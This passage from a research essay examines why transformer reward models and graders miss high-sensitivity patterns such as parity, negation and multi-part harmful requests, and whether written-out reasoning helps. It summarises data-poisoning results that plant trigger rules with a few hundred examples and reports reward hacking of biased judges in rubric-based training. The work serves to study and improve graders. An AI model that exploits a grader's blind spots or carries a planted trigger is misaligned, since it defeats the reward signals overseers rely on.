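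But models do not always miss rare patterns. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 examples were enough to teach a rare trigger rule to language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much ordinary data. One hundred examples were too few. In *PoisonBench* (2024), the effect of a planted preference scaled log-linearly with its share of the data, from 0.01 to 5 percent. These results need not conflict, because within one dataset the share and the number of examples rise together.

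A set of 100,000 random texts would contain about 98 examples of the ten-part conjunction, which is close to the number that was too few for the trigger rule. The comparison is loose because a trigger is a distinctive string, while each part of the conjunction is common in harmless texts. The conjunction may well need more examples than the trigger rule.

### Four kinds of failure in text

Dropping "not" from "do not take this medicine with alcohol" is a failure that depends on a single token. The transformer's design gives no reason to expect a grader to miss it. At ordinary lengths, transformers learn FIRST, a task whose answer depends only on the first symbol, and a single attention head can pick out one word. If a grader misses the error, the most likely causes are that few training pairs depended on a negation or that annotators overlooked the missing word.

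Negation is slightly harder across many topics, because "not" turns good advice into bad and bad advice into good. The label is the parity of two bits, one for the negation and one for whether the advice would be good without it. If the two kinds of advice are equally common, the word "not" alone carries no information about the label. Transformers learn two-bit parities easily when both bits are available, so the low-sensitivity bias predicts slower learning here and only weakly predicts a miss.

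*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) illustrates that small parities are learnable. The task was Rule 150, which sets each cell in a row to the parity of itself and its two neighbours. Two independently trained transformers reached 100 percent accuracy on held-out cases. When the researchers read off the predictions after each layer, they were all wrong after the first and all right after the second. Removing either layer cut accuracy to about 20 percent or less.

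A harmful request assembled from harmless parts is a conjunction, because each part might be an ordinary question and only the combination shows what the person is trying to do. Lack of exposure to such combinations predicts that a model will miss them. Confidence in that prediction is fairly high if the training data come from ordinary traffic, and much lower if developers have deliberately added such combinations. Corrupted inputs can also hide a conjunction. A preference for low average sensitivity adds little to these explanations, because the correct rule has a sensitivity of only 0.02, compared with 0 for always answering "acceptable".

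A conjunction should be easier for a learner to find than a parity, because each part is correlated with harm on its own. In the ten-part example, the presence of one part doubles the chance of harm, from one in 1,024 to one in 512. This signal is tiny, but it becomes strong if developers add enough harmful examples. A learner that finds only low-degree patterns would then probably add up the parts, so it might flag harmless requests that contain most of them. These false positives would be a sign that the model had learned something about the parts without learning the conjunction.

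Judging whether a long reply is dismissive on the whole is closer to the threshold pattern, since no single phrase decides it. Transformers learn MAJORITY well, so neither the low-sensitivity bias nor the search view predicts many misses overall. Errors should cluster among nearly balanced texts, where one phrase can change the correct judgment. That prediction is moderately confident, but it doesn't help much to identify the cause, because annotators probably disagree most about the same texts, and noisy labels would produce the same cluster.

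The bias applies most clearly to a sign that changes repeatedly in a proof, or a variable that a program switches on and off. The final value depends on whether the number of changes is odd or even, so missing one change reverses it. If there are dozens of changes and the text never states the current value, sensitivity and search are both reasons to expect a grader that scores the text in a single pass to fail. Transformers do so badly on 40-bit PARITY that we can be fairly confident of this. With only three or four changes, there is little reason to expect a lasting failure.

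### A test with planted rules

These predictions are hard to check on existing benchmarks because sensitive failures may also be rare or difficult for other reasons. The test below is an original proposal to separate these causes by planting rules of different sensitivity in preference data.

Choose five marker words that have nothing to do with the quality of a response, and insert each into a response with a probability of one half. In every planted pair, the two responses are otherwise equally good, and exactly one satisfies the planted rule. That response is the chosen one. Three datasets would use the same responses but different rules:

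| Rule | Combinations that satisfy it | Average sensitivity | Single-marker changes that should reverse the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first marker is present | 16 of 32 | 1 | 16 of 80 |
| at least three markers are present | 16 of 32 | 1.875 | 30 of 80 |
| an odd number of markers is present | 16 of 32 | 5 | 80 of 80 |

The value for the majority rule comes from the 20 combinations with two or three markers, which each have a sensitivity of 3. The other 12 combinations have a sensitivity of 0.

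Each dataset should contain the same number of planted pairs, mixed into the same ordinary preference data, with the labels swapped in 10 percent of the planted pairs. Ignoring the rule then raises the loss by 0.53 bits per planted pair in all three datasets. For every rule, a perfect learner would score the response that satisfies it higher by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A difference in results between the rules therefore can't come from rarity or label noise. The researchers would repeat the training with different numbers of planted pairs and models of different sizes, starting from both pretrained and random weights.

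They would then score minimal pairs in new texts that differ in a single marker and deserve different labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues have already used similar pairs, which differ mainly in one feature. *DynaCF* measures how far an edit moves the model's preference and whether it reverses that preference, and both measurements would suit this test. A grader that gives each marker a fixed value and adds the values up would rank only half of the parity pairs correctly, so the shortcut would be easy to detect.

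Changing one marker where the label should stay the same would test whether the model draws false distinctions. Under parity, every single-marker change reverses the label, so the equivalent test would change two markers at once. The researchers would also have to leave some of the 32 combinations out of training, because a model could otherwise memorise them all and pass without learning the rule.

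Accuracy alone could mislead, as *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) explains. In its experiments, planted irrelevant attributes correlated with the preferred response in training, and one of the tests reversed the correlation. A model that had learned to rely on the attributes in the opposite direction would do well on the reversed test without having learned to ignore them. The experiments therefore also measured the square of those attributes' contribution to the lead, which reveals reliance in either direction. The planted-rule test needs a similar check on the markers that are irrelevant under the one-token rule.

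The main views predict different results:

| View | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Transformers favor low average sensitivity | The lead is smallest for parity and largest for one token, and other designs such as LSTMs show a weaker version of this order. |
| Gradient training can't easily find high-degree patterns | Parity is again hardest, but it gets harder when the texts contain more irrelevant markers and easier when training starts with texts that contain few markers. |
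| Misses come from too few examples or noisy labels | The three rules do about equally well, and all improve as the number of planted pairs rises. |
| Pretrained features decide what is easy | Pretraining helps little with arbitrary markers but shrinks the gap when the markers are words whose combined effect the model already represents, such as negations. |

The first two views predict the same order, so it takes the variations in the second row to tell them apart. Going from 10 candidate markers to 50 raises the number of possible sets of five from 252 to about 2.1 million but leaves the average sensitivity at 5. If parity became much harder, sensitivity couldn't explain the change.

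Adding a conjunction of all five markers would test the effect of rarity. Its average sensitivity over random combinations is 0.31, and only one combination in 32 satisfies it. The researchers could train on it once at this frequency and once with half the responses satisfying it. If misses come from rarity, they should mostly disappear in the balanced version.

Balancing would also raise the average sensitivity over the training texts to about 2.6, because half of the texts would then have a sensitivity of 5. A bias against rules that are sensitive on the training texts would make the balanced version harder to learn, while a bias defined over random combinations would leave the rule easy to learn in both versions. The existing experiments on uniformly random bits can't distinguish these two forms of the bias.

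### Studies that come close to this test

Paren's experiments are among the closest, although they use short strings instead of text and no pretraining. In one set, each example contained two parity features, and half of each feature's bits were relevant. One feature had eight bits and matched the label 85 percent of the time. The other had between six and 12 bits and matched the label between 50 and 100 percent of the time. With at least 80,000 examples, the transformer and the MLP both learned the more reliable feature in every case, even when it was the longer one. (The transformer trained for more steps on larger datasets, but the MLP did not.) Enough examples can therefore overcome a preference for the easier rule.

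The result was worse with five features, each more reliable but also longer than the one before. A network had to use the most reliable features to classify every example correctly, and none came close to doing so on new examples. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer reached nearly 78 percent, far above the best MLP. With more data the MLPs did better, while the transformers never fully fitted their training sets. Because the features differed in reliability as well as length, this experiment, unlike the proposed test, doesn't hold the value of learning each rule constant.

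In experiments by Peters and colleagues, transformers learned sparse majorities and parities from corrupted inputs, though they learned parity much less reliably from run to run. These functions were nearly the same size as the proposed rules. The transformers also learned a task that combines several sparse parities, again from corrupted inputs, while LSTMs did not. It would therefore be surprising if a transformer could never learn the five-marker parity. More plausibly, the rules differ in how many planted pairs a transformer needs to learn them, and a test that recorded only success or failure could miss that difference.

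Researchers have also planted rules in reward models that read ordinary text. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a model trained on deliberately corrupted data reverses its preference when one meaningless token appears in the prompt. Its final preference is the parity of two bits, one for which response it would otherwise prefer and one for whether the token is present. A reward model can evidently learn a two-bit interaction, and a single token can have a very large effect on its preference. The planted rule is still much simpler than a parity of five tokens, and there is no equally common majority rule to compare it with.

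In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers gave a judge model a bias toward certain words, formats, tones or self-praise, one at a time, and used it to train other models on two datasets. In two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset, the trained model didn't exploit the bias. The researchers suspect that the rewarded behaviour was so rare in those domains that the model would have needed many more training steps to discover it. If they are right, a grader's blind spot can stay harmless for a long time because the trained model seldom produces the texts that would expose it, but longer training could make the blind spot harmful even if the grader doesn't change.

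## Whether written-out reasoning removes the difficulty

The theory so far concerns a transformer that reads its input once and returns a label. A model that generates text can instead write down intermediate results, called a scratchpad or chain of thought, and read them back before it answers. Some newer reward models write out an assessment in this way before giving a verdict, which might let them avoid the difficulty with sensitive functions.

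### From one sensitive function to many simple ones

To find the parity of 10110 in a single pass, a network has to compute a function with a sensitivity of 5. With a scratchpad, it can write down the parity so far after each bit. Each value depends only on the new bit and the previous value, and is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1.

| Step | New bit | Previous value | Value written |
|---|---|---|---|
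| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last value is 1 because the string has an odd number of ones. Each step has a sensitivity of 2, as it would for a string of 10,000 bits. Flipping the first bit still reverses the final answer, but by reversing each written value in turn, so no single pass has to respond to every bit.

Theorem 7 of Hahn and Rofin extends this to any finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. If a transformer writes down the state after each symbol, the sensitivity of each step stays below a constant, however long the string is, because the next state depends only on the current state and the next symbol. With eight states (three bits) and four symbols (two bits), the sensitivity is at most 5.

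At such low sensitivity, their theorem on sharp minima no longer implies a sharp minimum. To test this, they trained a small transformer to write running parities. Sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights change slightly, hardly increased with length and was still low at about 300 bits. In networks that answered PARITY directly, sharpness at about 30 bits had already reached the level predicted for very long strings. Those networks had vectors four times as large, so the flat trend is better evidence than the difference in level.

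A scratchpad also creates a new way to fail, because one wrong value reverses all the later ones. If each step independently has a 0.1 percent chance of error, the answer after 300 steps is right only about 77 percent of the time.

### Learning the steps

A step that depends on two bits has low degree as well as low sensitivity, so the search view also predicts that a scratchpad will help. Two papers from 2024 prove that it helps with sparse parities, provided the training data include the correct intermediate values.

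In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) combine the relevant bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The parity of 32 bits becomes 31 two-bit parities in five rounds. Because each intermediate result has its own label, the network can search for one pair at a time. If the input has 64 bits, there are 2,016 possible pairs in the first round, compared with about 1.8 billion billion possible subsets of 32 bits.

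They prove that a one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single gradient update if the number of examples grows slightly faster than the square of the string's length. This requires teacher forcing, where the network gets the correct earlier values while it learns each step. If it must use its own earlier values, it needs one update per round, plus a check that blocks later steps until the earlier ones produce useful values. They also prove that gradient methods need many more updates without intermediate labels, although this proof allows worst-case errors in the gradient.

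They also trained four versions of the network on 100,000 strings of 64 bits, with smaller updates than in the proofs. With 32 relevant bits, the results were:

| Intermediate labels | How the network handled earlier steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| no | applied itself 31 times, using its own values | learned nothing |
| yes | used its own values | improved on the steps, but never on the final answer |
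| yes | used its own values, with the check | learned the parity |
| yes | used the correct values | learned the parity |

The first row shows that repeated computation was not enough. The network could build the answer in stages, but a label for the final answer alone gave no useful signal about those stages. The design also made the task easier for the versions that succeeded. Kim and Suzuki fixed the feed-forward part in advance to turn the average of two bits into their parity, so the network only had to learn where to attend.

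Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, trained transformers with a standard GPT-2 design to compute the parity of the relevant bits in a string, with and without written steps that add those bits one at a time. On 30-bit strings, the number of examples needed without written steps grew exponentially with the number of relevant bits. On 100-bit strings, a one-layer network with one attention head could not learn the parity of four or more bits without written steps within the limit on examples. With them, it learned parities of 20 to 100 bits (the 100-bit case is PARITY itself), and the number of examples needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of relevant bits.

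Their theorems also show that learning the parity of k bits takes exponentially many examples in k without written-out steps, but a number roughly proportional to the string's length with them. The exponential bound assumes a network of limited size and a fixed number of passes through the data, and the theorems apply only to strings of many thousands of bits.

The number of passes over the training data affects whether networks can learn without written-out steps. With six relevant bits among 20, most of the networks that Wen and colleagues trained without steps reached perfect accuracy when they saw the same 10,000 examples up to 1,000 times. Five passes were enough for networks trained with steps. A network without steps also succeeded with 50,000 examples but failed with a million, which agrees with Paren's finding that more varied examples can slow a transformer's learning.

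These results don't distinguish the sensitivity account from the search view, because written steps lower both sensitivity and degree. The intermediate labels also reveal which bits matter, so whoever writes them must already know the rule. The experiments show that a transformer can learn a decomposition someone gives it, which is much easier than discovering one.

There is some evidence that written steps in ordinary language also depend on few earlier tokens. Wen and colleagues found that attention in Qwen2-7B, a pretrained model, was more concentrated when it processed grade-school math problems with full solutions than with only final answers. But they scored each text by the position where attention was most concentrated, and longer texts have more positions, so full solutions tend to score as more concentrated anyway.

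### The number of steps

A transformer that writes out the running parity after each bit writes as many values as there are bits. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that no chain of thought for PARITY can be much shorter. For strings of N bits, the chain's length must be Ω(N), which means at least some fixed fraction of N once N is large enough.

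The theorem assumes hard attention and a number of layers and heads that doesn't grow with N. It places few other restrictions on the network, whose width, weights and position encodings can all differ for each length. The bound is for the worst case, so some strings of each length might need fewer steps.

The proof builds on Hahn's argument about hard attention. Fixing a tenth of the input bits, for example, can ensure that each vector depends on at most c of the remaining ones. Amiri and colleagues then fix further bits to determine the written tokens one by one. With H heads in each of L layers, each token uses up at most cHL bits, so m tokens use up at most mcHL. If any bit is still free at the end, flipping it changes the parity but not the answer. A correct network must therefore write at least

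$$m\ \ge\ \frac{0.9\,N}{cHL}$$

tokens. The constant makes this a weak guarantee at ordinary lengths. In the earlier example of a two-layer network with one head per layer, c was about 440 million, so the formula requires only about one token per billion bits.

Their experiments give a more practical estimate. They trained two-layer networks with ordinary soft attention on strings of up to 500 bits, keeping only every second running parity, or every third, and so on. Training succeeded when they kept at least about every third value, or roughly 170 values for 500 bits. At that spacing, each value is the parity of three new bits and the previous value, so the networks could handle steps with a sensitivity of 4 but generally not much more. Longer training might raise that limit.

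Amiri and colleagues also considered a chain of thought made only of dots, which gives the network more positions to compute at but records no intermediate results. For PARITY, they prove that the number of dots must grow faster than any polynomial in N, and they give a construction that uses about 2<sup>N</sup>. For 40 bits, the construction uses about 1.1 trillion dots, compared with 40 running parities. In training, dots helped much less than running parities, even when there were many more dots than input bits.

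The bounds don't apply to soft attention, where Chiang and Cholak's construction computes PARITY without a chain of thought. Whether soft-attention transformers can learn to use a much shorter chain of thought is an open problem.

Only some rules require written steps. Amiri and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to find the middle digit of a product or the median of a list grows at least linearly with the length of the input, but AND needs none. Detecting a ten-part harmful request is an AND over its parts, so once a classifier can recognise the parts, this theory gives no reason why it would have to write anything to detect the combination.

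### Graders that write before they judge

The closest comparison on language is in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a single model to judge in two ways. In fast mode, the model reads both responses and immediately answers A or B, while in slow mode it writes out its reasoning first. The table compares the two modes of the paper's eight-billion-parameter model with four other graders of that size. RM-Bench is the test with subtle errors, and JudgeBench tests objective judgement on complex tasks.

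| Grader | Writes first | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode | no | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| Slow mode | yes | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | no | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | yes | 91.0 | 85.0 | not reported |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | no | 93.1 | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| J1-Llama-8B | yes | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 |

On RM-Bench, the slow mode made 40 percent fewer errors than the fast mode. In a four-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose from 77.7 percent in fast mode to 84.6 percent in slow mode, or 31 percent fewer errors. Both modes are given the two responses together, so the gain doesn't come from comparing them directly. Direct comparison is a confounder in most other tests of written-out reasoning, because a conventional reward model scores each response separately.

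Some of the slow mode's lead may come from extra training, however. Both modes were first trained on the same 20,000 preference pairs, but only the slow mode was then trained with reinforcement learning, which barely changed the fast mode's accuracy.

More training data can partly replace written-out reasoning. The newer Skywork model returns a number directly and learned from 20 million annotations, 1,000 times as many examples. It beat the slow mode on two of the three benchmarks but not on RM-Bench. Written-out reasoning also doesn't guarantee a gain. J1-Llama-8B was barely ahead of the older Skywork model on RM-Bench and far behind it on the other two.

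*Think Twice* (2025) similarly found that models that wrote a critique before scoring did not consistently beat those that returned only a score. One family of reasoning models beat both kinds, but only above 14 billion parameters. *SHE* (2025) used reward models to train a system for judging search results in online shopping. The system did only slightly better with a reward model that wrote out its reasoning (an F1 score of 77.66) than with one that didn't (77.31), though the task was not designed around subtle errors.

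The overall RM-Bench score also combines two abilities, noticing errors and ignoring style. Wu and colleagues report that models that write out their reasoning do better on the hard pairs, in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style, while models that return only a number do better on the easy pairs. A grader that stopped rewarding style would show this pattern even if it noticed no additional errors. Pairs with matching styles would better test whether writing helps a grader notice small errors.

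The slow mode writes hundreds of tokens where the fast mode writes one, so Wu and colleagues built a hybrid that reasons only when the fast mode's confidence is low. On RM-Bench, the hybrid scored 87.9 percent, 0.3 points below reasoning every time, and used 22 percent fewer tokens. On JudgeBench, it used only 6 percent fewer. A near-tie like the one between the cat answers would probably trigger reasoning, but a confident preference for the wrong answer would not. The small drop in score on RM-Bench suggests that confident errors that reasoning would have corrected were rare there.

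### What the gain could mean

The sensitivity account predicts a gain from written-out reasoning, but at least two other explanations would also account for one. The extra tokens give the model more computation, which could help with any hard judgement. Writing may also make better use of pretraining. *RRC* (2026) describes generative reward models as making full use of language models' text-generation abilities, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that these reward models generalise better to unfamiliar data.

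The training method makes the pretraining explanation more plausible. Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final verdict and the format, not the intermediate steps. In Kim and Suzuki's experiments, a final label alone taught the network nothing about the steps of a long parity. The grader therefore probably had useful ways of reasoning before this training began. Wu and colleagues chose Qwen3 models partly because those models could already reason.

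The cat example also fits the pretraining explanation better. A useful assessment would require recalling one fact and comparing it with one word, so written-out reasoning would have no long chain of dependencies to break into steps.

The planted-rule test from the previous section could separate the explanations if it also varied what the grader writes before its verdict. It would need perhaps 30 markers instead of five, since a transformer can probably learn to compute a five-marker parity in one forward pass. Researchers would train the same model on the same pairs under each condition, keep the amount of writing equal, and include some pairs with one-word factual errors. The table lists each explanation's predicted gain over an immediate verdict.

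| Text before the verdict | Lower sensitivity per step | Extra computation | Pretrained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| meaningless filler | none | a gain on all hard pairs | none |
| a running record of the markers | large for parity, little for one marker | about the same as filler | little, since the markers are arbitrary |
| facts about the topic | none on the planted rules | about the same as filler | a gain on factual errors only |

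A running record also gives the model extra labels in training, so the experiment should include another grader that learns to predict the same intermediate values but can't read them back. If this grader did as well as the one that writes, the labels would explain the gain, but if it did worse, reading the values back would matter in itself.

Even if the sensitivity explanation is right, writing out reasoning helps only if the grader records the relevant values. Suppose a program switches a variable on and off 30 times. If the grader only praises the program's structure, its verdict still depends on all 30 switches at once. Noting the variable's value after every switch or two would make each step easy.

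The verdict also has to depend on what the grader wrote. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) points out that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, and proposes training with feedback on each sentence. A developer could test whether the verdict depends on the written assessment by changing one recorded value so that the verdict should reverse, then letting the grader continue from there. If the verdict stays the same, the grader isn't using what it wrote.
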